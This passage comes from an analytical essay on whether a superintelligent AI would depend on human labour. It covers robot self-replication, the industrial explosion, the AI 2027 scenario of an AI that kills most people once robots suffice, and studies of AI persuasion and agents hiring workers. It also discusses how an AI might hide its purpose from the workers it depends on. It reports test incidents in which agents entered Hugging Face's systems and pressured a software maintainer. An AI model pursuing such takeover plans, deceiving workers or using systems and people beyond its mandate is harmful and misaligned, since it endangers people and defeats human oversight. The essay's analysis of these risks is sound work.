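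Sceptics answer that the power stations would fail within days or weeks, long before the robots had built much. This is a strong objection if the AI runs in a large data centre, but it doesn't apply if the AI has its own solar panel. Rooftop panels can last 25 to 30 years. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and some wiring. If the AI can run without the grid, the main reason for expecting it to fail quickly no longer applies, and the dispute is then about how much computing it needs and how well the robots can copy themselves.

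How long a superintelligence could run on stockpiled chips depends heavily on how much computing it needs. A million spare chips, each good for six years of use, would last 600 years if it needed 10,000 at a time and the spares didn't decay in storage, but only six years if it needed all of them at once. A superintelligence that fits on a few household chips is therefore a much greater danger after a collapse than one that fills a data centre.

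The AI might also make chips by simpler methods than people use. Manufacturers choose equipment that makes chips cheaply in huge numbers, which is partly why their machines are so complicated. An electron beam can draw fine circuit patterns with much simpler equipment, but it is too slow for companies to use in mass production. An AI with no customers to supply could fill warehouses with these machines and accept the slow output. This would remove only one obstacle, because the AI would still need pure silicon, clean rooms and dozens of other manufacturing processes.

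A robot built from old car parts may be clumsier and wear out sooner than the robot that built it, and its own copies may be worse still. The robot population survives only if each robot builds at least one replacement as good as itself before it breaks.

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a formula for a similar condition, though they are writing about a future with people in it. They define *P* = (*r*/*δ*) × e^(*Ka*), where:

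- *r* is the number of new robots that each existing robot produces in a year, before any effect of numbers.
- *δ* is the share of robots that drop out of use each year.
- *a* is the number of robots in billions.
- *K* measures how much a larger robot population raises each robot's output.

Robot production by robots is self-sustaining only if *P* is above 1. Suppose a fifth of the robots wear out each year and each robot builds a tenth of a new one a year. If *K* is zero, *P* is 0.5, and the population shrinks unless people keep adding to it. If each robot instead builds 0.3 of a new one a year, *P* is 1.5, but the population still grows by only about 10 per cent a year and takes seven years to double. If *K* is 1, robots that build only a tenth of a new one a year would also become self-sustaining, but only once there were about 690 million of them. Robots might therefore need human help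 for a long time and then stop needing it quite suddenly.

These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has data on robots that build robots without people. The formula also counts whole robots and ignores where their parts come from. A robot factory could have a *P* well above 1 while people made all its chips, and it would stop when the chips ran out.

### Robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the number of industrial robots in factories worldwide rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to a record 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

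Humanoid robots, which could use equipment designed for people, are still rare. *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* (2026), a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, puts worldwide sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000 in 2025. Many buyers wanted the robots to generate training data for AI rather than do useful work, and carmakers testing humanoids usually had fewer than ten. Bank of America expects manufacturers to deliver 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

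Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that better control software would make robots much more useful. He writes that industrial arms surpassed human arms in strength and precision more than fifty years ago, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great expense. Newer systems learn from recordings of people operating machines remotely, and can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that robot hands are already better than these hooks.

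The amputees are good evidence that simple hands are enough for a lot of skilled work if a capable mind controls them, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will be able to control them that well. Folding laundry is also much easier than finding a leak in a cooling system, where the robot has to diagnose the fault, reach an awkward pipe and avoid breaking anything else.

Robots also need their own supply chain. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian report, cites Elon Musk's remark that nearly all the components of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, are new and have no existing supply chain. Rzeczpospolita mentions a factory where the Chinese company UBTech uses humanoids to assemble other humanoids. The factory is a test of one of the skills AI Impacts has in mind, and UBTech has made no secret of it. But assembly is only the last step in making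 a robot, and other factories have to supply the motors, batteries and chips.

### The industrial explosion

An "industrial explosion" is very fast growth in physical production after AI takes over cognitive work. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, divides it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology takes over.

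The first stage best fits the claim that a superintelligence would use people and their tools. The labour force already exists, and a worker with good instructions can do jobs that would otherwise need years of training. According to the essay, people would be most productive just before machines replaced them. This would make the danger harder to see, because workers would have good pay and plenty of job offers until very near the end.

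*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates how fast the number of robots could grow from the income each one earns. If a humanoid that costs $100,000 earned $200,000 a year, it would pay for itself in six months. Owners could then spend the income on more robots, so the number of robots might double within months, and outside investment could make it grow faster still. But this estimates only how quickly the money for new robots might arrive. If the factories had no spare motors, more money would at first only raise the price of motors.

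Binder estimates physical growth more directly, from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries and show, for instance, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. He uses them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and nearly all the output went into building more capacity. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to human consumption instead, output would double every 20 months.

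The build-up before that would be slower. Binder thinks that if human-level AI arrived today, the whole economy would take several years to double its production. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He thinks more people might work in factories during this boom, because investors would compete for construction workers.

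Binder's figures are cautious in one respect, because he assumes no superintelligence and no new technology. But his tables record only what industries buy and leave out what their workers know. He has to assume that robots can already do every job, including those whose methods nobody has written down, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy would grow. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could be sure, without practice, that it could do those jobs. Binder's figure of annual doubling therefore applies only after machines have mastered human skills, and doesn't show how long that would take.

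Binder also considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in twenty. The workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to the claim that a few tasks that are hard to automate would prevent rapid growth. But such an economy would still stop if those people stopped working. Self-sufficiency, unlike growth, requires machines to do all the essential work, including the task that proves hardest to automate.

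### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, a superintelligence called Agent-5 is advising the US government and running much of the economy by mid-2028. The United States and China create special zones with few regulations, where AI plans the new factories. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

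In this story, a superintelligence needs human labour in its factories for about eighteen months. By late 2029, people realise they are obsolete, except those in a few niche industries that still sell to the robot economy. The AI waits until mid-2030 to kill almost everyone, because by then it has more power and is more certain to succeed.

A million robots a month is about twenty times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025. The federation didn't assume anything like a superintelligence in its forecasts, so they don't refute the scenario. AI 2027 compares the build-up with the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and predicts that the change would be faster with superintelligences in charge. The comparison is reasonable for final assembly but weaker for chips, because chip factories take years to build and car plants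 can't be converted into them.

AI 2027 also points out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a robot economy could copy itself about as fast. But a car factory buys its steel, tools and electronics from others, so we can't infer from its output how long it would take to copy those suppliers too. Binder's calculation includes the suppliers and still comes to about a year. It supports the growth rate better than the car factory does, though not the scenario's dates. AI 2027 refers readers to Forethought's analysis and says it basically agrees, so the two should not count as independent estimates.

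The robot numbers give a rough check on whether people could be obsolete by the end of 2029. If monthly output doubled over that year, the zones would make about 17 million more robots. Each could work around the clock, so together they might replace 70 million people on 40-hour weeks. That is a small part of the world's workforce, but it might be enough to supply an AI that didn't need to feed or house anyone. The number of robots therefore doesn't make the scenario absurd, but they would have to include machines that could do every essential job in the chip industry.

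### How long people would be needed

No one has a good estimate of how many robots a self-sufficient AI would need. Suppose it needed 100 million and started with 100,000, which is about how many humanoids there would be at the end of 2026 under Bank of America's forecast. That thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which would take ten years if the population doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. Converting car factories to make robots could provide enough of them at the start to make some of the early doublings unnecessary. But if even one job in chip-making remained unautomated, the AI could still need people long after it had 100 million robots.

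A much shorter period would require a different technology. A commenter on *the industrial explosion* suggests engineered organisms, since fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days and don't depend on worldwide supply chains. Large numbers of small creatures could merge into bigger ones and build ordinary factories. If this worked, people might be needed only for the first laboratory work. But fruit flies took a very long time to evolve, and nobody has shown that an engineered organism could make a chip or repair a power line.

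At the other extreme, an AI that had to rebuild industry from scrap might take centuries, but people would already be dead, so the delay wouldn't make them useful. The AI would need people only for as long as it was better off keeping them than risking a start from scrap. A patient AI that wanted to be certain of surviving would keep people until it had tested the whole chain. One that feared a rival, or expected people to discover its plans, might act earlier and accept a slow recovery.

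The most defensible estimate seems to be that a cautious superintelligence working through ordinary robots would need human labour for anywhere from a few years to a decade or two. AI 2027 is near the short end because it assumes a very fast build-up and enthusiastic governments. AI Impacts gives no number, but its argument about untested skills supports a longer period. These estimates all start from the arrival of superintelligence. If it arrived after companies had already automated mines, power stations and chip factories for profit, it could need human labour for much less time.

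### Leverage that people don't know they have

While an AI still needed people, they could stop it by refusing to work, but only if they knew there was something to stop. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, almost two years before robots make them obsolete. Throughout 2028, workers could still walk out of the factories that the AI, Agent-5, is having them build, but they have no reason to because the pay is excellent and the AI seems trustworthy.

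Workers who don't know how much their work is worth can't ask for its full value. For example, the engineers who service chip-printing machines could hold up the supply of new advanced chips everywhere by stopping work. If they knew that a superintelligence depended on them, they could demand almost anything. But if they thought they worked for an ordinary manufacturer, they would probably ask for an ordinary pay rise, which the superintelligence could easily afford.

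Even so, the AI's need for people would give them some protection, as it does in Thompson's models, and the AI would have a reason to prevent wars that might close their factories. People could also get in its way by accident, for example by striking over pensions or refusing to extend a mine. The AI would then have to accept the delay or take more interest in the dispute than an ordinary customer would, which might expose it.

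This protection would weaken if firms automated the same work for profit, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company that replaced its repair crew with robots would remove a group of people who could still refuse to do the work, and its managers would have no commercial reason to count that as a loss.

People could keep some of their leverage even if they hadn't discovered a superintelligence plotting against them. A commenter on Understanding AI proposes banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers still need people to maintain them. The commenter thinks inspectors could detect such dexterity more easily than a hidden internet connection, but admits that the ban would have a huge economic cost. Binder expects that if one country refused the robots, others would accept them and grow vastly richer. A narrower rule could reserve a few critical jobs for people, such as servicing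 chip-printing machines. It would cost much less, and fewer countries would have to agree to it, because few have chip factories.

Even people who knew about their leverage might find it hard to use. Cutting off electricity would quickly stop an AI in a data centre, but a general blackout would also stop hospitals and water pumps, so a government that only suspected danger would hesitate. Refusing to make new chips would do much less harm, but the AI could keep using its existing chips for another five to seven years.

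## What AI systems have so far got people and machines to do

As long as a superintelligence needed human labour, it would have to keep getting people to do what it wanted. Today's systems are far weaker, but researchers have measured how well they persuade people, and a few agents have begun to hire workers. The results are evidence about the premises on capability, agency and reach, though people often arranged much of what the systems seem to have achieved.

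### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI systems against several groups of human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned person or AI system without being told which it was, and then rated the statement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

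The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and held practice conversations. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed opinions more than any group did:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
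| 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

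The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information.

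This is strong evidence for part of the capability premise, since the AI systems beat some of the best human arguments in an area Bostrom's definition includes. But they won by being fast, the kind of advantage a speed superintelligence would have. At human speed, they found no arguments that a good debater would have missed.

Each participant in the experiments also heard from only one persuader. In the contests that matter most for the strength premise, such as an attempt to persuade a minister, staff and rivals would argue the other side. The results show that an AI can move a stranger's opinion further than a person can, but not that it would win if the two argued against each other.

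### What makes an AI persuasive

A superintelligence might be almost irresistible if persuasiveness rose steeply with general ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how persuasiveness varies, using 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of opinion change.

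Training and instructions mattered more than a model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive did. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and the first model sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

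Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. That counts against stories in which an AI reads someone's life history and finds the right words to persuade them, at least for today's models and political opinions. A superintelligence might make much better use of the same information. The result also doesn't cover blackmail, which uses personal information very differently from an argument about housing policy.

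The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer who rewarded a system only for changing minds could therefore produce one that misled people, even if nobody had asked it to. Drexler warned of a similar problem with scoring advice by whether clients accept it. The problem can arise even if the system has no goals of its own.

### How long the effects last

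In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers followed up with participants in the contest with debaters and canvassers, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

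A single conversation with an AI can still have a faint effect most of a year later. The fading hardly matters for a one-off decision, such as a vote next week, but a system that needed an engineer's cooperation for five years couldn't rely on one good conversation. It would have to keep talking to her, which would take the system little effort but give her more chances to notice something odd. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

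### From opinions to actions

To get a factory built, an AI system would have to persuade people to act, not just to agree with it. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

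The AI was therefore about three times as effective as the professional canvassers. But the sum was tiny, and the researchers had only just given it to the participants. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier conversation nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied a wider range of actions with 14,779 British adults. To sign a real petition, participants had to open a separate website and enter their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI about the cause raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

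In the first of these experiments, the AI easily got people to sign petitions but had much less success in getting them to do a few minutes of boring work. Participants could raise more money for the cause by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without one of the eight petitions.

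There was also no sign that the versions of the AI that were best at changing opinions got the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. The AI changed the opinions of people who didn't support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. We therefore can't use the results on opinions to predict how well an AI would get people to act.

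The result about signatures suggests that a system looking for helpers would have an easier time finding people who are already sympathetic and giving them a reason to start than converting opponents. In Yudkowsky's laboratory story, the system needs only one such person. But a system that needed particular people, such as the few engineers who can service a chip-printing machine, couldn't choose them based on whether they already agreed with it.

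None of these experiments measured sustained obedience, in which people keep following instructions for weeks or years, and make sacrifices to do so, when they could stop. That demands much more of people than a signature or a small donation. The researchers paid people to take part, the conversations were short, and the actions took little effort or money.

### Money, campaigns and crowds

Outside experiments, people have sometimes acted for an AI or because of one. Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X, posts text from a language model that the artist and researcher Andy Ayrey trained. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange with the account. Later that year, someone else created a cryptocurrency inspired by the account's jokes. The account promoted the cryptocurrency, and supporters sent the account coins that were for a while worth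 more than a million dollars.

Ayrey had built the model, had final say over its posts and controlled its money. Andreessen knew he was giving to an AI project, and people who bought the cryptocurrency mostly hoped to sell it for more. The case shows that an account can attract money while being open about being an AI, and that with cryptocurrency the system may not need a bank account in its own name, but not that the model could have kept or spent the money against Ayrey's wishes.

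*If Anyone Builds It* cites the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which came closer to loyalty. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI had built the product and trained the model that flattered these users, but neither its staff nor the model organised the protest.

The users acted together and in public, without instructions, and changed a large company's decision. A system that wanted to avoid being switched off might benefit from that kind of attachment without asking for help.

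In 2025, language models organised a storytelling event in a San Francisco park. The group that ran the project had told them to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The models planned the event and invited people online, and about two dozen came. People also supplied the computers and accounts, and a volunteer helped run the event. But the models chose many of the steps, so this is modest evidence that language models can coordinate people who know they are dealing with an AI. The audience came for an unusual evening out, and some probably came because AI had organised it.

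In 2024, crowds gathered in Dublin for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, after a website that used AI to produce its listings had announced it. The site's operators made money from advertising and had chosen to publish the page. The model had no plan to gather anyone, and a careless human writer could have caused the same confusion. The case supports the reach premise, since many people will act on text without checking where it came from, but it isn't evidence that the AI had agency.

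### Agents that advertise for workers

Paying people is a more dependable way to get them to do work than relying on their curiosity. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs and pay people to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count, and that the agents usually work for a company or a developer.

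Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 advertisements that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through software connections and 204 through the ordinary website. Some of the 99 may not have come from agents acting alone, because a person can use the same connections, and software operating a web browser could have posted some of the 204. The workers had no reliable way to tell, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human.

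The advertisements offered 12,049 places, at a median price of $25 per worker, and attracted 50,953 applications, about four for every place. But little of the work seems to have been done. Advertisers had marked only 37 of the 303 jobs as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling a place. The data are good evidence that people will apply to work for an unknown client that might be a machine, but weak evidence that agents can turn applicants into finished work.

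Some of the jobs appeared to involve fraud or impersonation. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for this, but only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their owners had approved. They also point out that workers see the task but not its purpose, which is what a deceptive superintelligence would want. In the same study, seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 advertisements with only one false alarm, which gives some reason to think people could police this kind of hiring. But the rules were designed to catch jobs that were suspicious in themselves, and would probably miss a harmless-looking job that served a harmful plan.

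Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to find work on the site and earned nothing in two days. No agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email, which put him off. Futurism adds that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up, so the agent had a human client.

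Rogers stopped replying. The agent could offer money and repeat itself, but it couldn't make him answer. Joe Wilkins, also writing for Futurism, describes a site that at first had many people and hardly any agents. It later displayed examples of apparently successful jobs, including one in which a man in Tokyo held up a poster. A superintelligence would presumably write better job advertisements, but in early 2026 this market was short of agents with useful work to offer.

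### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, comes closer to an example of an AI in charge of people over time. The start-up Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the goods, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). When one applicant mentioned the missing picture, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. The shop opened on 1 April 2026.

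Luna, the AI that runs Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). The company runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way. The café's main AI agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by telephone and made the job offers. People do the physical work in both places. In San Francisco, for example, the staff greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

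Before Luna could hire anyone, Andon Labs signed the lease, set up the technical systems and opened Luna's bank and email accounts. Its staff also helped with permits. They gave Luna a list of early priorities, including hiring someone to run the shop, and they still approve large purchases, according to NBC News. One employee acted as Luna's main human contact, and a separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company to any breach.

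Luna seems to make most of the routine decisions. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own name, it makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and asks a "Board" for help when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. An agent's description of its own work is not very reliable evidence, but the division of labour described here is consistent with what reporters found.

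In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a human employee, the first firing by an AI boss that the company knew of. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) quotes the company as calling this "a single event". The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had forgotten it. Andon Labs staff told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable.

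Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to LobsterBlog, a newsletter that summarises a report in TIME, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a manager made it clear that he or she wanted that result. If that is right, the headline has the relationship backwards, and the people were using Luna to get a recommendation for a decision they had already made.

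Both accounts suggest a manager that is too passive rather than one that seeks control. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports his view that agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them. Even after the dismissal, when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late in July, Luna, by then running on a newer model, recorded this as no issue.

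The shop supports the reach premise fairly well. People took a job from an AI they knew to be an AI, and some worked under it for months. It gives the agency premise little support, because Andon Labs set the goal and Luna often needed reminding to pursue it. The staff's obedience also depended on a contract with a company that could pay them and that they could sue. Luna's authority came from that company, much as it would for an assistant in a firm's software, and even with that authority Luna couldn't get one employee to arrive on time.

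The shop had sales but no profit, and according to LobsterBlog, its balance after five months was $61,186. At that rate, a system that had to pay its helpers from its own earnings would have gone bankrupt within about a year. This is one shop using 2026 models, and a better agent might do far better. But it suggests that an AI can write excellent code and still have trouble earning enough to hire a workforce.

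### Incidents during tests

In two incidents in 2026, agents took more initiative than Luna did. In July, during a test, OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressed a software maintainer to cooperate, but the maintainer refused.

In both cases, the testers had assigned the agents' goals. But an agent pursuing an assigned goal can still use other people's machines or pressure a stranger if it treats them as means to finish the task. This limited agency may be enough to cause harm, though it gives no reason to expect the agent to keep seeking power once the task is over.

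The Hugging Face incident also shows that agents can sometimes use machines without persuading anyone. An agent that tries to recruit a person has to wait for an answer, and the person may refuse. The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can be an effective obstacle, but we can't infer from one refusal how often others would give in.

### Extrapolating to a superintelligence

Today's AI systems can find applicants for odd jobs, manage a shop assistant and out-argue a champion debater in text, so a superintelligence that was better at nearly everything could too. Software can already get people to do physical work, which some sceptics doubt. But people supplied the money, accounts and legal standing that made much of this possible, and greater intelligence wouldn't automatically provide them.

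It is much harder to predict how persuasive a superintelligence would be. The trend in the 2025 study relates persuasion to computing, not to intelligence. Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.6 points of opinion change. If that continued, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computing, which makes irresistible persuasion look remote. But better training produced larger gains than a tenfold increase in computing did. All the models also relied on argument in a short chat. A superintelligence could spend months with someone, earn her trust, pay her or lie about who it was, and results from short chats can't predict how well that would work.

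Averages can also mislead because they describe the effect on a typical participant, whereas a system that needed one accomplice could contact millions of people and ignore everyone who refused. If only one person in 100,000 would follow a stranger's strange instructions, a system that could reach ten million people would have about a hundred candidates. However, someone it contacted might report it long before it had found them all. The evidence about averages is more relevant to a plan that needs a large workforce or a few specific experts.

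Sustained obedience would be the most informative thing to measure, and researchers could test it with harmless work. They could recruit a thousand volunteers who agree to some deception and can leave at any time. Each would take instructions from either an AI or a skilled human manager for a month. The tasks would gradually become more tedious and harder to explain, while the pay stayed the same. Halfway through, someone the volunteer trusted would warn that the work might serve a purpose the volunteer would object to. The researchers would count how many carried on, how many quit and how many reported the manager.

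The number who reported it would give a real figure to replace the 2 per cent guessed in the earlier example about secrecy. Researchers would also have to record every time they helped the AI, or they might credit it with their own work, as some headlines about Luna did. And they would need to repeat the test as models improved. If each new generation kept more people working despite the warnings, that would support the view that intelligence brings power over people. If the share hardly changed while the models became much better at everything else, Grace's view that power depends mainly on money, allies and trust would look considerably stronger.
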